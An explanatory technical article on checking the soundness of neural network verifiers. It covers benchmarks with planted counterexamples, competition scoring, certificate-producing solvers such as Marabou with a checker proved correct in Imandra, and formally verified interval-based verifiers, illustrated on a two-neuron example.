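# Certifying verifiers and formally verified verifiers for neural networks

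## Why a verifier's answer needs support, and two ways to give it

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a statement about its behaviour, and tries to determine by calculation whether the statement holds for every input in some range. Testing cannot do this because the range contains too many inputs to try. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, the networks advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance, angles and speeds of an intruding aircraft, and picks one of five advisories (weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right or clear of conflict). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes one of the properties that the system's engineers wrote down, which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder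 is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. When a verifier reports that a property holds, the user usually has only that report to inspect. Researchers have tried two remedies. The verifier can produce evidence for each such answer, and a second, much smaller program then checks that evidence. Alternatively, someone can prove once, with a machine checking each step, that the verifier's algorithm never reports that a property holds when it does not.

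### Networks, queries and answers

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result $z$ through an activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it computes one linear function until some neuron's $z$ crosses zero, and then a different one.

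A query $Q$ consists of a network $f$, a set $X$ of allowed inputs and a set $B$ of bad outputs. $X$ is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The question is whether some $x$ in $X$ has $f(x)$ in $B$. If such an $x$ exists, the right answer is SAT (the constraints are satisfiable), and $x$ is a violating input, or counterexample. Otherwise, the right answer is UNSAT and the property holds. For ACAS Xu, $X$ might contain the head-on encounters and $B$ the outputs that mean "clear of conflict". In a robustness query, which many benchmarks use, $X$ contains every input within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a given one, and $B$ contains the outputs where a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

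A verifier is sound if its UNSAT answers are always right, and complete if it always reaches SAT or UNSAT given enough time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the entrants to the field's annual contest, including two of the simpler tools that show how a verifier can lack either property. SuperSimple computes bounds on the network's outputs and replies "unknown" whenever they are too loose to decide, so its design is sound but incomplete. SobolBox estimates the range of the network's outputs from samples and reports UNSAT if the estimate does not overlap the bad region. Its author calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound".

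### How a complete verifier searches

The verifier first computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on each neuron's $z$, given the input box. Where $l \ge 0$ the ReLU simply returns $z$, and where $u \le 0$ it returns 0, so in both cases the neuron is linear and causes no trouble. The hard neurons have $l < 0 < u$. For these the verifier replaces the exact relation $y = \max(0, z)$ with a linear relaxation:

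$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The three inequalities describe a triangle that contains every true pair $(z, y)$ and many false ones. Once every undecided neuron is relaxed, the query becomes a set of linear inequalities, and standard methods can test whether they have a solution. If they have none, the answer is UNSAT, because the relaxation adds possible behaviours and removes none. If they have one, it may rely on false pairs that the triangles allow, so the verifier must do further checks.

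The verifier does so by branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron and splits the query into a case with $z \le 0$, where $y = 0$, and a case with $z \ge 0$, where $y = z$. It computes tighter bounds for each case, discards the cases that the bounds rule out, and splits the rest again. (Some verifiers split the input box instead.) Splitting all $k$ undecided neurons gives at most $2^k$ cases, in which the inequalities are exact, so the search is complete in principle. UNSAT means the verifier has ruled out every leaf of this tree of cases.

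One UNSAT can therefore depend on a very large number of small calculations, and one missed case or one bound that is slightly too tight can make it wrong. The code is also complicated. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, propagates bounds on graphics processors, tunes its relaxations by gradient ascent, adds cutting planes, and calls the commercial solver Gurobi on some benchmarks, all in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Probably no one could establish that either program is sound by reading its code.

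### What each answer comes with

A SAT answer needs little trust, because it comes with the violating input. Anyone can run the network on that input and check the output, and a single run is enough except in borderline cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, because of floating-point rounding. For 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set, and re-ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output then missed the bad region by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not count against another tool's UNSAT answer.

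An UNSAT answer is a claim about every input in $X$, so it does not come with a single input that can be run through the network to check it. A search for counterexamples can fail either because none exists or because one is well hidden. In the contest, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer, so an UNSAT stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou answered UNSAT on every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, and no competitor could refute any of these answers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in Marabou's use of an external solver.

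### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues wanted queries whose correct answer is SAT but whose counterexamples a verifier would not find by chance, so they trained networks to have such counterexamples. For each network, they drew random inputs and gave them random labels. For half of the inputs, they also chose a point near the edge of the allowed box, at least 98% of the permitted distance away, and gave it a wrong label.

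Training then minimised the sum of two losses. One pushes the network to misclassify the chosen point, but only by a small margin (0.01 in the scores), because a large error makes the point easier for an attack to find. The other is adversarial training, which searches the box for inputs that the network misclassifies and trains the network to classify them correctly. These aims conflict, and training produced no hidden counterexamples when each step used only the latest attack. It worked when Zhou and colleagues also reused the attacks from up to 300 recent epochs. Afterwards they attacked every network much harder than during training, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and kept only the planted points that survived. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. They added 260 ordinary queries so that developers could not assume every answer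 was SAT.

An UNSAT on any of the 206 planted queries is an error. The table lists the networks on which Zhou and colleagues found at least one such error. Where a cell shows a range, the figure depended on whether the tool split neurons or the input box.

| Network | Planted queries | α,β-CROWN: wrong UNSAT | NeuralSAT: wrong UNSAT | Marabou 2023: wrong UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
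| Average pooling, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 9 | 67–100% | 33–100% | 0% |
| Tanh activation | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vision transformer, one input channel | 10 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Vision transformer, three input channels | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. The library's code relied on a pooling window always moving by exactly its own width. In these networks the window moved by a different amount, so the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the bug because they shared the faulty code, although different groups built them. The specific cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, but its developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth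 verifier, PyRAT, made no errors on the planted queries, though neither could process the vision transformers.

The benchmark catches only gross errors, though. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. The tools had to discard between 38% and 45% of the new cases in each round of branch and bound before they returned UNSAT on even one planted query. Passing SoundnessBench is therefore fairly weak evidence that a verifier is sound, although failing it is conclusive.

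VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of the benchmark with 50 instances, all of them SAT according to its description. Kaulen and colleagues report results for three tools. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample for every instance. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 and answered UNSAT on 12. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, found none and answered UNSAT on 18.

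The points awarded for those 30 UNSAT answers depended on the scoring rule. The organisers first counted a counterexample as valid only if it violated the property without any tolerance when they replayed it. Under that rule the UNSAT answers drew no penalty and earned ten points each, which left NeuralSAT with 420 points and CORA with 180. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, all 30 answers counted as errors, and the scores fell to −1,500 for NeuralSAT and −2,700 for CORA. If the benchmark's description is right, the exact rule had rewarded two tools for 30 false claims. Some of the claims may have been true in exact arithmetic, since, as Ladner and colleagues point out, a tolerance can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one. Neither set of scores shows which claims were true, and the tools supplied no evidence for their UNSAT answers that could be checked.

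None of this means that verifiers are usually wrong. The same contest included 100 queries built from logic formulas with known answers, half SAT and half UNSAT, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got every one right. But other queries with known answers have exposed errors. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built queries whose answers are known by construction, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. General-purpose software verifiers also make errors when they analyse a network's program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that 3% of their verdicts were incorrect and most of the rest were inconclusive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier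 that is sound in theory can still be wrong about the network as deployed.

### Two guarantees

Other fields met this problem earlier. Algorithm researchers call a program certifying if it returns, with each answer, evidence that makes the answer easy to check. Dieter Kratsch, Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and Jeremy Spinrad brought the term into use in 2003, in work on graph algorithms. For example, a program may have to decide whether a graph can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. A certifying program returns such a colouring if there is one, and otherwise a cycle of odd length, which makes the colouring impossible. George Necula's proof-carrying code, from the late 1990s, applied a similar idea to software from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys certain safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the code.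 Developers of SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas that involve arithmetic, later adopted the same approach when their solvers grew too complex to trust. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) connects this history to neural networks.

For a neural network query, the evidence, or certificate, can record the tree of cases and a short reason why each leaf contains no violating input. A checker is a program that reads the query and the certificate, then accepts or rejects the certificate. The solver that produces the certificate is called a certifying verifier, and users don't have to trust it.

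The two routes aim at different statements. Let $V$ be a verifier and $C$ a checker. For a formally verified verifier, the statement to prove is

$$\forall Q:\quad V(Q) = \text{UNSAT} \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\exists x \in X:\ f(x) \in B.$$

For the certifying route, it is

$$\forall Q\ \forall c:\quad C(Q, c) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\exists x \in X:\ f(x) \in B.$$

The checker's statement does not refer to the solver. It holds for any data given as the certificate $c$, including the output of a buggy solver, a corrupted file or a forgery. It therefore still holds however often developers or an AI system rewrite the solver.

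If a solver with the pooling bug had emitted certificates, a checker with the right definition of pooling would have rejected those that relied on the wrong bounds, and the user would have had no answer instead of a false one. Any certificate that was valid despite the bug would have supported a correct UNSAT. A formally verified verifier cannot give a wrong UNSAT as long as the network and arithmetic match the definitions its proof assumes. But it may well be slow or fail to decide, because its developers can use only methods they have proved correct. Komendantskaya calls direct verification of a mature solver "close to infeasible".

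Neither statement guarantees an answer. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would satisfy its statement, and so would a checker that rejected everything. Experiments are needed to measure how often, and how quickly, a system reaches a reliable UNSAT.

The two statements are logically close. If a checker $C$ has the guarantee above, then for any solver $S$, a verifier that answers UNSAT exactly when $C(Q, S(Q))$ accepts satisfies the first statement. Conversely, a formally verified verifier is a checker that ignores its certificate and redoes the search. The two approaches differ in how much the proof has to cover. With certificates, it covers only the confirmation of a search that another program has finished, and without them it has to cover the search as well.

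The checker is also a program, so its answer needs support too. One can trust the checker because it is short, test it, or prove it correct in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. Komendantskaya sets two conditions for the approach: the checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and there must be strong guarantees that its code is correct. Marabou's first checker, written in C++, met only the first condition. Its code had no proof of correctness, and it used floating-point arithmetic, so it was open to the same doubts about rounding as the solver. A later checker, written and proved correct in the theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic.

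## One small network handled both ways

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show both routes in full. The input $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and

$$z_1 = x, \quad z_2 = -x, \quad h_1 = \max(0, z_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, z_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The question is whether $y$ can reach 1.5, so the bad set $B$ contains every output with $y \ge 1.5$. Only the first neuron contributes when $x$ is positive, and only the second when $x$ is negative. So $y = |x|$, which never exceeds 1, and the right answer is UNSAT. A verifier has to reach this answer from the layers, without that shortcut.

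### Interval bounds and a split

The simplest way to bound every neuron is interval bound propagation (IBP), which works forward from the input bounds, layer by layer. Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0, 1]$, and $y$ lies in $[0, 2]$. That range includes 1.5, so IBP can't decide the query. The range is too wide because IBP treats the two neurons as independent. It allows $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, although $h_1 = 1$ needs $x = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ needs $x = -1$.

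Larger networks have the same problem. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for a certain one-dimensional dataset of three points, interval analysis cannot prove any feed-forward ReLU network completely robust, whatever the network's shape. Completely robust networks exist for such data, so the limit comes from the method of proof.

The remedy is to split the input box at $x = 0$. The table shows the bounds on the whole box and on each half.

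| Input $x$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $[-1, 0]$ | $[-1, 0]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 0]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ |
| $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1, 0]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 0]$ | $[0, 1]$ |

On each half $y$ is at most 1, so the verifier answers UNSAT.

Zero is a convenient place to cut. If the verifier had cut at 0.5 instead, the piece $[-1, 0.5]$ would have given an upper bound of exactly 1.5, which does not exclude the bad outputs. A second cut at $-0.25$ would then have completed the proof with three pieces. The choice of cut affects how long the search takes but not whether an UNSAT result is correct, so the correctness proof does not need to cover the heuristic that chooses the cut. Brucker and Stell (2025) proved in *(Extended) Interval Analysis* that splitting converges under two conditions,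 both of which hold here. The function must be Lipschitz continuous (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input), and shrinking an input interval must never push the output interval outside the old one.

### What a proof assistant has to check

A formally verified verifier needs a proof that bounds like those in the table are right for every network it accepts. For this example the proof rests on four lemmas:

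- **Addition.** If $a \in [l, u]$ and $b \in [l', u']$, then $a + b \in [l + l',\, u + u']$.
- **Scaling.** If $a \in [l, u]$, then $wa \in [wl, wu]$ when $w \ge 0$, and $wa \in [wu, wl]$ when $w < 0$.
- **ReLU preserves order.** If $l \le a \le u$, then $\max(0, l) \le \max(0, a) \le \max(0, u)$.
- **Covering.** Every $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ lies in $[-1, 0]$ or in $[0, 1]$.

*Interval*, a theory file that comes with the proof assistant Isabelle, already contains the addition lemma. The first three lemmas then combine by induction, since if the bounds on one layer contain the true values, so do the bounds on the next. *BernBRS* (2026) contains a pen-and-paper proof of this kind, which handles the signs by splitting each weight matrix into its positive and negative parts.

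The last step uses covering to treat $[0, 1]$ and $[-1, 0]$ separately. Suppose some $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ gave $y \ge 1.5$. If $x$ is in $[0, 1]$, scaling puts $z_2$ in $[-1, 0]$, the ReLU lemma makes $h_2$ zero, and addition gives $y \le 1$, which contradicts $y \ge 1.5$. If $x$ is in $[-1, 0]$, the same argument works with the neurons exchanged.

Suppose a programmer forgets to swap the bounds under a negative weight and uses $[wl, wu]$ throughout. On the full box, $z_2$ gets the reversed interval $[1, -1]$, $h_2$ gets $[1, 0]$, and $y$ gets $[0 + 1,\, 1 + 0] = [1, 1]$. The program returns UNSAT without splitting. That answer is correct, so a test on this query would not reveal the bug. But if the query asks whether $y$ can be 0.5 or less, the program also returns UNSAT, because its lower bound is 1. This is wrong because $x = 0.5$ gives $y = 0.5$.

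The result can be worse in a verifier that treats a region as empty when a lower bound exceeds an upper bound. This inference is valid when the bounds are correct, and *BernBRS* includes it in the same lemma. With the faulty rule, such a verifier would treat the whole input box as empty and return UNSAT for every query about this network.

In a proof assistant, the error shows up before the program runs on any query. To verify the faulty rule, the developer must prove that $l \le a \le u$ implies $wl \le wa \le wu$ for every $w$. This is false because multiplying $l \le a$ by a negative $w$ gives $wl \ge wa$. For example, if $w = -1$, $l = 0$ and $a = 0.5$, then $wl = 0$ but $wa = -0.5$. The developer has to correct the rule or restrict it to weights that are not negative. Brucker and Stell have a general scaling lemma that puts the endpoints in order after multiplying, and another that keeps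 their original order and explicitly assumes $w \ge 0$.

### The same query as linear equations

A certifying verifier can treat the query as a problem in linear equations. The layout below follows *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues. Each neuron gets an extra variable, $aux_i = h_i - z_i$, the amount the ReLU adds to its input. This variable is 0 when the neuron is active ($z_i \ge 0$) and $-z_i$ when it is inactive ($z_i \le 0$).

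| Row | Equation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | $h_1 + h_2 - y = 0$ | output |
| $e_2$ | $x - z_1 = 0$ | first neuron's input |
| $e_3$ | $-x - z_2 = 0$ | second neuron's input |
| $e_4$ | $h_1 - z_1 - aux_1 = 0$ | definition of $aux_1$ |
| $e_5$ | $h_2 - z_2 - aux_2 = 0$ | definition of $aux_2$ |

The starting bounds are $[-1, 1]$ for $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and $[0, 1]$ for $h_1$, $h_2$, $aux_1$ and $aux_2$. The question adds $y \ge 1.5$.

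Setting $x = z_1 = z_2 = 0$, $h_1 = h_2 = aux_1 = aux_2 = 1$ and $y = 2$ satisfies these constraints, but this solution is false because a ReLU with input 0 must return 0. The split at $x = 0$ that worked for IBP doesn't help by itself, because the false solution has $x = 0$ and so belongs to both halves. IBP passes each new bound on $z_2$ through the ReLU, whereas the five rows contain no such step.

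So the solver splits on the second neuron. In the inactive case, $z_2 \le 0$ and $h_2 = 0$, and in the active case, $z_2 \ge 0$ and $aux_2 = 0$. With the extra variable, both cases change only bounds, and the five rows stay as they are.

### How a vector of multipliers refutes a leaf

Every row equals zero in any true solution, so any weighted sum of the rows must equal zero too. Take one multiplier per row, $w = (w_1, \dots, w_5)$, add up the rows, and collect the terms into $\sum_j c_j v_j$, where the $v_j$ are the variables. Within their bounds, the largest value this sum can take is

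$$\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, u(v_j) \;+\; \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, l(v_j),$$

where $u$ and $l$ give each variable's upper and lower bound. If this maximum is negative, the sum cannot be zero, and the leaf has no solution. The vector $w$ is then a Farkas vector for the leaf.

For the inactive leaf, $w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ is enough. It selects the first row alone, and since $h_2 = 0$,

$$h_1 + h_2 - y \;\le\; 1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5.$$

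For the active leaf, the solver supplies $w = (1, 1, 1, -1, -1)$. In $e_1 + e_2 + e_3 - e_4 - e_5$ the terms in $x$, $z_1$, $z_2$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ all cancel, which leaves

$$aux_1 + aux_2 - y \;\le\; 1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5.$$

Both maxima are negative, so the checker accepts both leaves.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, showed how a solver can obtain these vectors with little extra computation. The Simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, adds multiples of rows to one another. The solver only has to record the multiples, and when a row contradicts its bounds, that record gives the vector. By Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear systems, a suitable vector exists whenever the constraints at a leaf have no solution. The checker's soundness needs only the easy converse, that a vector with a negative maximum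 rules out every solution. Desmartin and colleagues proved this converse in Imandra.

A checker must confirm that the cases cover every allowed input, as well as checking each leaf. Suppose the second weight were $-2$, so that $z_2 = -2x$. Then $x = -1$ gives $y = 2$, and the right answer is SAT. In the inactive case $h_2$ is still 0, so the vector $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ still refutes that leaf. If a solver omitted the active case, through a bug or by design, a checker that examined only the leaves it received would accept a false UNSAT. An IBP verifier that bounded only the half $[0, 1]$ would make the same mistake.

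Desmartin and colleagues guard against this with a checker that confirms each ReLU split refers to a ReLU in the query and computes the bounds for both cases itself. They also proved that any solution of a query before a split is a solution of at least one of the two cases after it. This lemma serves the same purpose as the covering lemma in the other approach.

### Two certificates that fail

Suppose a faulty solver attaches the first vector, $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, to the active leaf. There $h_2$ can be as large as 1, so the maximum of $h_1 + h_2 - y$ is $1 + 1 - 1.5 = +0.5$. The expression can therefore equal zero, so the vector doesn't rule out a solution and the checker rejects the certificate. The leaf still has no solution and the UNSAT result is still correct, but this certificate doesn't prove it.

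The other failure comes from the starting bounds. The bound $aux_1 \le 1$ holds because $aux_1 = \max(0, -z_1)$ and $z_1 \ge -1$. Subtracting the interval of $z_1$ from that of $h_1$, without using the ReLU relation, gives $[0, 1] - [-1, 1] = [-1, 2]$, so $aux_1 \le 2$. This looser bound is also correct, and *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses it in its encoding. But with this bound, the second vector's maximum at the active leaf is $2 + 0 - 1.5 = +0.5$, so the checker rejects the vector.

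No other vector would work there, because the looser bound allows a new false solution with $x = -0.5$, $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.5$, $aux_1 = 1.5$ and $y = 1.5$. So the solver has to split on the first neuron as well. The same two vectors then refute the two new leaves, with maxima of $-0.5$ and $-1.5$, and the certificate has three leaves instead of two.

A starting bound that is too loose adds an extra split, but one that is too tight can make the answer wrong. For example, $y$ reaches 0.8 at $x = 0.9$, so the query $y \ge 0.8$ is satisfiable. If a certificate could set the upper bounds of $h_1$ and $aux_1$ to 0.5 without proof, the two original vectors would both give $0.5 + 0 - 0.8 = -0.3$, and the checker would accept a false UNSAT.

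The checker must therefore derive the starting bounds from the network, or the user must trust the program that supplied them. Deriving them requires a pass of interval propagation, and proving that pass correct requires the same interval lemmas as the verified route. The starting bounds are part of the query in Desmartin and colleagues' soundness theorem, so the theorem does not establish whether they follow from the network.

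### What each route computed, stored and proved

| | Formally verified verifier | Certifying verifier with a verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | interval bounds on three boxes | solver: one split and two vectors; checker: two weighted sums, plus the starting bounds if it derives them |
| Stored | the answer | the answer, one split and ten multipliers |
| Proved, once for all queries | interval addition and scaling, ReLU order, covering | a negative maximum refutes a leaf, covering; also the interval lemmas if the checker derives the starting bounds |

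On a network this small, neither approach has much advantage over the other. As the search gets longer, a certificate of this kind needs increasingly more storage than a verified verifier, because it keeps a vector for every leaf, with one multiplier per row, whereas the verifier can discard each box once it has bounded it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits.

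The certifying solver can use any search method, but it can rely only on facts that the checker's rules can justify. The triangle relaxation from the previous section gives $h_1 \le (x + 1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1 - x)/2$, which together imply $y \le 1$ without a split. None of the five rows expresses those inequalities, so a checker would need a new rule to accept them, and someone would have to prove that rule sound. A verified verifier would need essentially the same proof before it could use the triangle relaxation.

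## Marabou: certificates from the solver and a checker proved correct

Marabou searches as the previous section described, with Simplex for the linear equations and case splits for the ReLUs. In 2022, Isac and colleagues wrote the C++ checker and modified Marabou to emit a certificate with an UNSAT answer. To their knowledge, no other neural network verifier could emit one. Desmartin and colleagues followed in 2025 with the verified checker in Imandra.

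### An explanation for every bound

The vectors in the previous section refuted a leaf directly from its starting bounds. A real solver also derives new bounds as it runs. For example, it can derive $z_1 \le 0$ from $z_1 = x$ and $x \le 0$, and may then use that to tighten another bound. One run can contain many thousands of these steps. The checker is given none of them, only the leaf's ground bounds, which come from the query and from the splits above the leaf. The certificate therefore has to show that the contradiction follows from those ground bounds.

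Marabou could store a separate justification for every tightening, but this would use a great deal of memory, and many of the tightenings never contribute to a contradiction. Isac and colleagues keep just two vectors per variable, $f_l$ for its current lower bound and $f_u$ for its current upper bound. Each vector has one multiplier per row, and the weighted sum of rows that it describes yields the bound from the ground bounds alone. A ground bound needs no explanation, so its vector is zero. When the solver uses an equation $e$ of the form $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$ to lower the upper bound of $x_i$, it also updates the vector:

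$$f_u(x_i) := \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, f_u(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, f_l(x_j) + \mathit{coef}(e),$$

where $\mathit{coef}(e)$ contains the multipliers that produce $e$ from the original rows. The rule for lower bounds is the mirror image.

Take the small network again, at the leaf where the second neuron is active and so $z_2 \ge 0$. Row $e_3$ is equivalent to $x = -z_2$, which gives $x \le 0$ and $f_u(x) = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. Row $e_2$ is equivalent to $z_1 = x$, which gives $z_1 \le 0$ and

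$$f_u(z_1) = f_u(x) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0).$$

Adding $e_2$ and $e_3$ gives $-z_1 - z_2 = 0$, so $z_1 = -z_2$, which is at most 0 because of the split. The solver used $x$ to derive the bound, but $x$ does not appear in the explanation.

With $n$ variables and $m$ rows, the solver stores $2n$ vectors of length $m$, no matter how many bounds it tightens. For the small network, this means 16 vectors of five numbers each. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the difference $f_u - f_l$ is a Farkas vector for the leaf. Isac and colleagues proved that whenever Simplex returns UNSAT, it has found a conflict of this kind.

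The certificate must also include the tree of cases, so Marabou builds a proof tree as it searches. Each split adds two children, and the bounds that define the two cases become new ground bounds with zero vectors. The children inherit every other bound and its vector. Those vectors stay valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds, so the bound an inherited vector proves is at least as tight as the one the solver recorded. The 2022 version had no auxiliary variables, so its active case also adds the row $h - z = 0$.

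### Lemmas for facts that need the ReLU

Some useful bounds do not follow from the rows. With the looser starting bound $aux_1 \le 2$, the active leaf of the small network had a false solution with $x = -0.5$ and $h_1 = 1$, so the solver also split on the first neuron. It could have avoided that split because it already had the bound $z_1 \le 0$, and a ReLU whose input is at most 0 returns 0, so $h_1 = 0$. No weighted sum of the rows can prove this, because the false solution satisfies every row and every bound at the leaf.

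Marabou records this kind of step as a bound-tightening lemma. The lemma contains the new bound, the rule that justifies it, and a Farkas vector for the bound it started from. Here the new bound is $h_1 \le 0$ and the vector is $(0, 1, 1, 0, 0)$, which explains $z_1 \le 0$. Once the checker has confirmed the lemma, the new bound counts as a ground bound at that node and everywhere below it. The vector $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ then refutes the leaf, since

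$$h_1 + h_2 - y \;\le\; 0 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.5,$$

and the certificate has two leaves instead of three.

The solver and the checker must agree on the rules in advance. Isac and colleagues support five of them for a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$:

| Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|
| $h \ge l$, with $l > 0$ | $z \ge l$ |
| $z \ge l$, with $l > 0$ | $h \ge l$ |
| $h \le u$ | $z \le u$ |
| $z \le u$, with $u \le 0$ | $h \le 0$ |
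| $z \le u$, with $u > 0$ | $h \le u$ |

All five follow easily from $h = \max(0, z)$.

### The C++ checker and the 2022 test

The C++ checker compares the query with the root of the tree, then visits the nodes in depth-first order. At each split, it confirms that the two children are the two cases of a ReLU in the query and updates the bounds. It checks each lemma's vector and rule, and at each leaf it computes the weighted sum and tests whether its maximum is negative. None of this requires division, which makes the arithmetic more stable than the solver's. Isac and colleagues proposed trusting this program because it is much simpler than a verifier.

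The implementation supported proof production only in Marabou's Simplex core and in the procedures that tighten bounds from single rows. Bound-propagation components that did not support it yet were switched off, but preprocessing stayed on, although it had no proof support either. Preprocessing ran before proof production began, so the certificates start from the preprocessed query. If preprocessing had tightened a bound too far, a certificate could have passed every check and still supported a false UNSAT.

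Isac and colleagues ran their test on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, 180 queries in all. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113. The certificates for these had over 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them, or about one in 19,000. The rejected leaves belonged to 16 queries, so the certificates for the other 97 passed completely. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves. One had many more, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations contain very small coefficients or some other source of numerical trouble.

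A rejected leaf may still have no solution, as one of the failed certificates in the previous section showed. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver, which found each one UNSAT in under 20 seconds. So the test found faulty certificates but no wrong answers. It also suggests using a fast floating-point solver for nearly all of the search and a slower, more precise one for the few leaves that fail. If the second solver also produces proofs, its proof can replace the faulty vector. Otherwise, the user has to trust cvc5 for those leaves.

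Producing certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving. The 5.7% is the time spent keeping records, and it presumably excludes any slowdown from turning off the unsupported components, because the experiments ran without them.

### Rewriting the checker in Imandra

Imandra is both a theorem prover and a programming language based on a subset of OCaml. Desmartin and colleagues could therefore prove their theorem about the same function they run, with no separate mathematical model that might differ from the code. Because the arithmetic is exact, rounding cannot make a zero or slightly positive maximum appear negative.

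In this checker a certificate is a tree with two kinds of node. A leaf holds a list of numbers, the Farkas vector. An inner node holds a split and two smaller trees. The split either refers to a ReLU, by the positions of its three variables $z$, $h$ and $aux$, or divides the range of a single variable at some value $k$. The checking function is recursive:

1. At a leaf, it combines the vector with the rows and the current bounds, and accepts if the result is negative.
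2. At an inner node, it confirms that a ReLU split matches a ReLU in the query, works out the bounds for both cases, and calls itself on each subtree with those bounds. It accepts only if all of these checks succeed.

When a certificate fails, the function can report where, which points to the search state in which Marabou went wrong.

### The soundness proof

The theorem is that if the function accepts a tree for some rows, bounds and ReLU constraints, then no assignment of values satisfies them all. The proof is by induction and follows the function's recursion, with the leaves as the base case.

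For the leaves, Desmartin and colleagues rewrite the query as a list of linear polynomials. Every row becomes an equation $p_i = 0$, and every bound becomes an inequality $q_j \ge 0$, so that $h_1 \le 1$ turns into $1 - h_1 \ge 0$. A valid certificate adds multiples of the $p_i$ to non-negative multiples of the $q_j$ in such a way that all the variables cancel and a negative number remains. For the inactive leaf of the small network, the sum is

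$$(h_1 + h_2 - y) + (1 - h_1) + (0 - h_2) + (y - 1.5) = -0.5.$$

Suppose the leaf had a solution. Each $p_i$ would be zero there and each $q_j$ at least zero, so the sum could not be negative, which is a contradiction. This proof, with its auxiliary lemmas, takes nearly 200 lines of Imandra. As the previous section noted, soundness doesn't need the other direction of Farkas' lemma.

Other proof assistants already had proofs of Farkas' lemma, but some relied on large libraries about matrices. The polynomial form suits Imandra's automation better, but it requires an extra proof that the polynomials describe the same problem as the matrix and two lists of bounds that Marabou's certificates refer to. The matrix rows caused little difficulty in this proof. The bounds took more work because the code builds each bound's polynomial from its position in the list, while the test that a solution respects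 its bounds steps through the list recursively, and the proof had to connect the two.

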